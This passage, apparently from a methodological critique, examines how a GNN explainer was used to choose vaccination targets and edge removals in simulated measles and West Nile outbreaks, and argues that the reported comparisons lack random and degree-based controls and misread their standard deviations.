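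Using the same vaccination probability for all the targeted strategies does not guarantee that they give the same number of doses or give them equally early, though Branda and colleagues call the comparison fair on that basis. If 30% of people are immune before an outbreak, at most 70% can be infected at its peak, regardless of which people are immune. On the block model, vaccinating the 30% with the fewest contacts in advance would therefore have kept the peak more than 20 percentage points lower than any ordinary strategy did.

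A fair test needs two comparison strategies that use the same number of doses on the same schedule as the explainer's. One would vaccinate a random 30% of nodes, and the other the 30% with the highest degree.

### Estimating the missing controls

We can estimate the effect of a random 30% with a standard result for the SIR equations. If people mix evenly and have k contacts each, and R = βk/γ, the largest share infected at once is

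1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

With the measles parameters, R is about 1.9k. Vaccinating a random 30% in advance leaves each unvaccinated person with 0.7k susceptible contacts, and only 70% of the population can be infected, so the result is 0.7 times the formula's value for 0.7k contacts.

| Network | No vaccination, reported | No vaccination, formula | Random 30%, formula | Explainer's 30%, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
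| BA | 74% | 75% | 48% | 31% |
| Random geometric | 95% | 95% | 65% | 22% |
| Block model | 95% | 94% | 65% | 54% |

The formula gives peaks that are too high for the other three networks, where clustering or separate parts slow the spread.

On the block model, vaccinating people at random would achieve about three quarters of the reduction credited to the explainer. The choice of whom to vaccinate can hardly account for the rest. The 300 best-connected people have about 60 contacts each, so removing them eliminates at most about 18,000 of the 26,220 edges. The other 700 people would keep at least 23 contacts each on average, for which the formula gives a peak of 62%, still above the reported 54%. Something else probably differed between the simulations, such as the number or location of the first cases.

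A good choice of nodes can make more difference in the BA network, because its hubs matter. The explainer's peak of 31% is well below the estimated 48% for a random choice, so its scores may contain useful information about the network, but degree might contain as much. If the 30% of people with the most contacts were immune, the degree formula would put the epidemic threshold for the remaining people at a transmissibility of about 0.58. The disease's transmissibility is 0.66 if β and γ are continuous rates, and 0.92 if they are monthly probabilities. The disease would therefore be much closer to the threshold than before, and the peak might be as low as the explainer's or lower.

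The random geometric graph shows the largest difference from the estimate. Vaccinating people in the right places could divide this network into separate regions, an effect the formula does not account for. Only the actual controls could show whether the explainer found such places.

### What the reported deviations measure

Branda and colleagues give a mean and standard deviation for each peak, such as 95.30% ± 0.22 for the random geometric graph without vaccination. The 0.22 seems to be a fraction, meaning 22 percentage points. In the Malawian village, the mean peak without vaccination over five runs is 31.2 people, so the runs can't all have had the same peak. The smallest possible variation would give a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the reported 0.12 is too small to be in percentage points.

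The reported standard deviation of 22 points is too large for five peaks that average 95%, because no peak can exceed 100%, which limits the deviation to about 11 points. A deviation of 22 points would fit a single outbreak in which the infected share jumps to 95% and then falls by 44% a month for the rest of the 24 months. The reported figures therefore probably describe how infections rose and fell over time, and they can't be used to tell whether the strategies differed by more than chance.

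The death rates vary by chance too. The simulated disease kills about two in every 1,000 people it infects, so each run has only a few deaths. On the BA network, the reported death rate was 0.12% with no vaccination and 0.30% with random vaccination, although vaccination cannot cause deaths in the model. The 0.10% death rate with the explainer's chosen nodes vaccinated is therefore weak evidence that vaccinating them saved lives.

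### Why removing most of the edges changed so little

Removing 70% of the edges lowers the block model's mean degree from 52 to 16. The degree formula then gives a threshold of at most 0.07 for any degree distribution, and the transmissibility of 0.66 is still nearly ten times that. The random geometric graph keeps a mean degree of 19, so the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.06 or less, though the graph's strong clustering raises the true value. An epidemic that eventually infects almost everyone is therefore unsurprising on either network.

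However, fewer contacts should slow the disease, so that more people recover before the last ones fall ill. With the remaining edges, the formula for the peak gives 85% on the block model and 87% on the random geometric graph, but the reported peak is 94% on both. On the BA network, the formula gives 45%, but the reported peak is 63%. On all six networks, removing 70% of the edges lowered the peak by less than three percentage points compared with the best ordinary vaccination strategy.

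One possible reason is that the removal took effect only after the peak, although Branda and colleagues write that they removed the edges before the simulation. If they did, the result on the block model is evidence against the explainer's ranking, or at least against using it for containment. Only about 7,500 edges connect the four communities, and the experiment removed more than 18,000. If the ranking had put the connecting edges first, removing them would have isolated the communities completely, and the disease could then have infected 94% of the population only if every community had a case at the start.

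The Malawian village allows a stricter check. After the removal, 42 of its 139 edges remain. Each new infection needs at least one edge, so an outbreak that starts with one case can infect at most 43 of the 80 people. The reported peak of 32% means that an average of 26 people were ill at once, which is possible but hard to reach. The disease would have to spread along at least 25 of the 42 edges, and all 26 people would have to be ill in the same month, even though 44% of those infected recover each month. If the remaining edges were randomly placed, people would have about one contact each, and a single case would usually lead to only a few others.

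The number of first cases would help explain this, but the measles study does not give it. Branda et al. (2025) infected a random 1% of nodes at the start in an earlier study that adapted the simulation code ExDiff also builds on. In the village, that would be about one person. Each additional first case raises the limit by one, so 26 people ill at once would be much easier to explain if there were eight or ten first cases. A peak made up mostly of first cases would also be weak evidence about which edges spread the disease.

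### What a fair win would mean

If the explainer's choices did beat both a random 30% and the 30% with the highest degree, that would be good evidence that it can find people worth vaccinating. It would not show that those people were superspreaders, because the best people to vaccinate can be poor starting points for an outbreak, as X was in the earlier example of two groups connected through one person.

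A drop in infections after vaccinating the chosen nodes also would not show that the explanation was faithful to the model. Infections would also fall if the explainer did not use the GCN and returned a good centrality ranking, so this test also needs the control with untrained weights.

The experiment does show that vaccinating 30% of a population early can greatly reduce the peak of even a very infectious disease, and that this benefit still occurs when the explainer picks whom to vaccinate. It also shows that researchers can use an explanation to choose an intervention and then measure the outcome, which they cannot do with a heat map alone. Branda and colleagues have published their code, so adding the missing controls should mostly require running more simulations.

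### Other interventions

Branda, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based epidemic modeling of West Nile Virus*, used ExDiff to choose which contacts to cut between birds, mosquitoes and humans in a 1,000-node network with one community for each. Removing a share of the highest-scoring edges between humans and mosquitoes made human infections peak earlier and at a lower level. Removing edges between birds and mosquitoes had a smaller effect.

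Humans in this model can catch the virus only from mosquitoes, so cutting human–mosquito contacts should protect people even if the explainer's ranking is useless. A useful control would be to remove the same number of randomly chosen human–mosquito edges, but the study doesn't report one. Branda, Ahmed and their co-authors describe the results as a conceptual guide to setting priorities, not as evidence for an actual mosquito-control programme.

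*Network-Based Multi-Layer Model Using Machine Learning for Optimal Vaccine Prioritization* (2026) compares vaccination guided by a GNN with several other strategies on a real contact network. The GNN's strategy produced the lowest peak and the fewest infections overall. Strategies based on degree, betweenness and the layers of the network gave similar peaks, which the paper attributes to the network being dense and only weakly divided into communities. This is evidence that a GNN can help choose whom to vaccinate, but the study does not test an explainer, because the GNN guides the choice directly.

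Explanations may be more useful as a source of ideas to test. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) proposes a two-stage method for turning them into hypotheses about interventions. Researchers would still need to test these hypotheses by comparing strategies that all have the same resources.

*Learn to Vaccinate* (2025) uses no explainer, but its design would suit this purpose. Its algorithm first infers a contact network from records of who was infected when. The paper then compares strategies for choosing whom to vaccinate on that network, including random choice. All but one of the other strategies beat random choice, which the paper takes as evidence that the algorithm had learned the network well. This inference is more convincing than the one in the measles study because random choice shows how much vaccination achieves without any knowledge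 of who is connected to whom.
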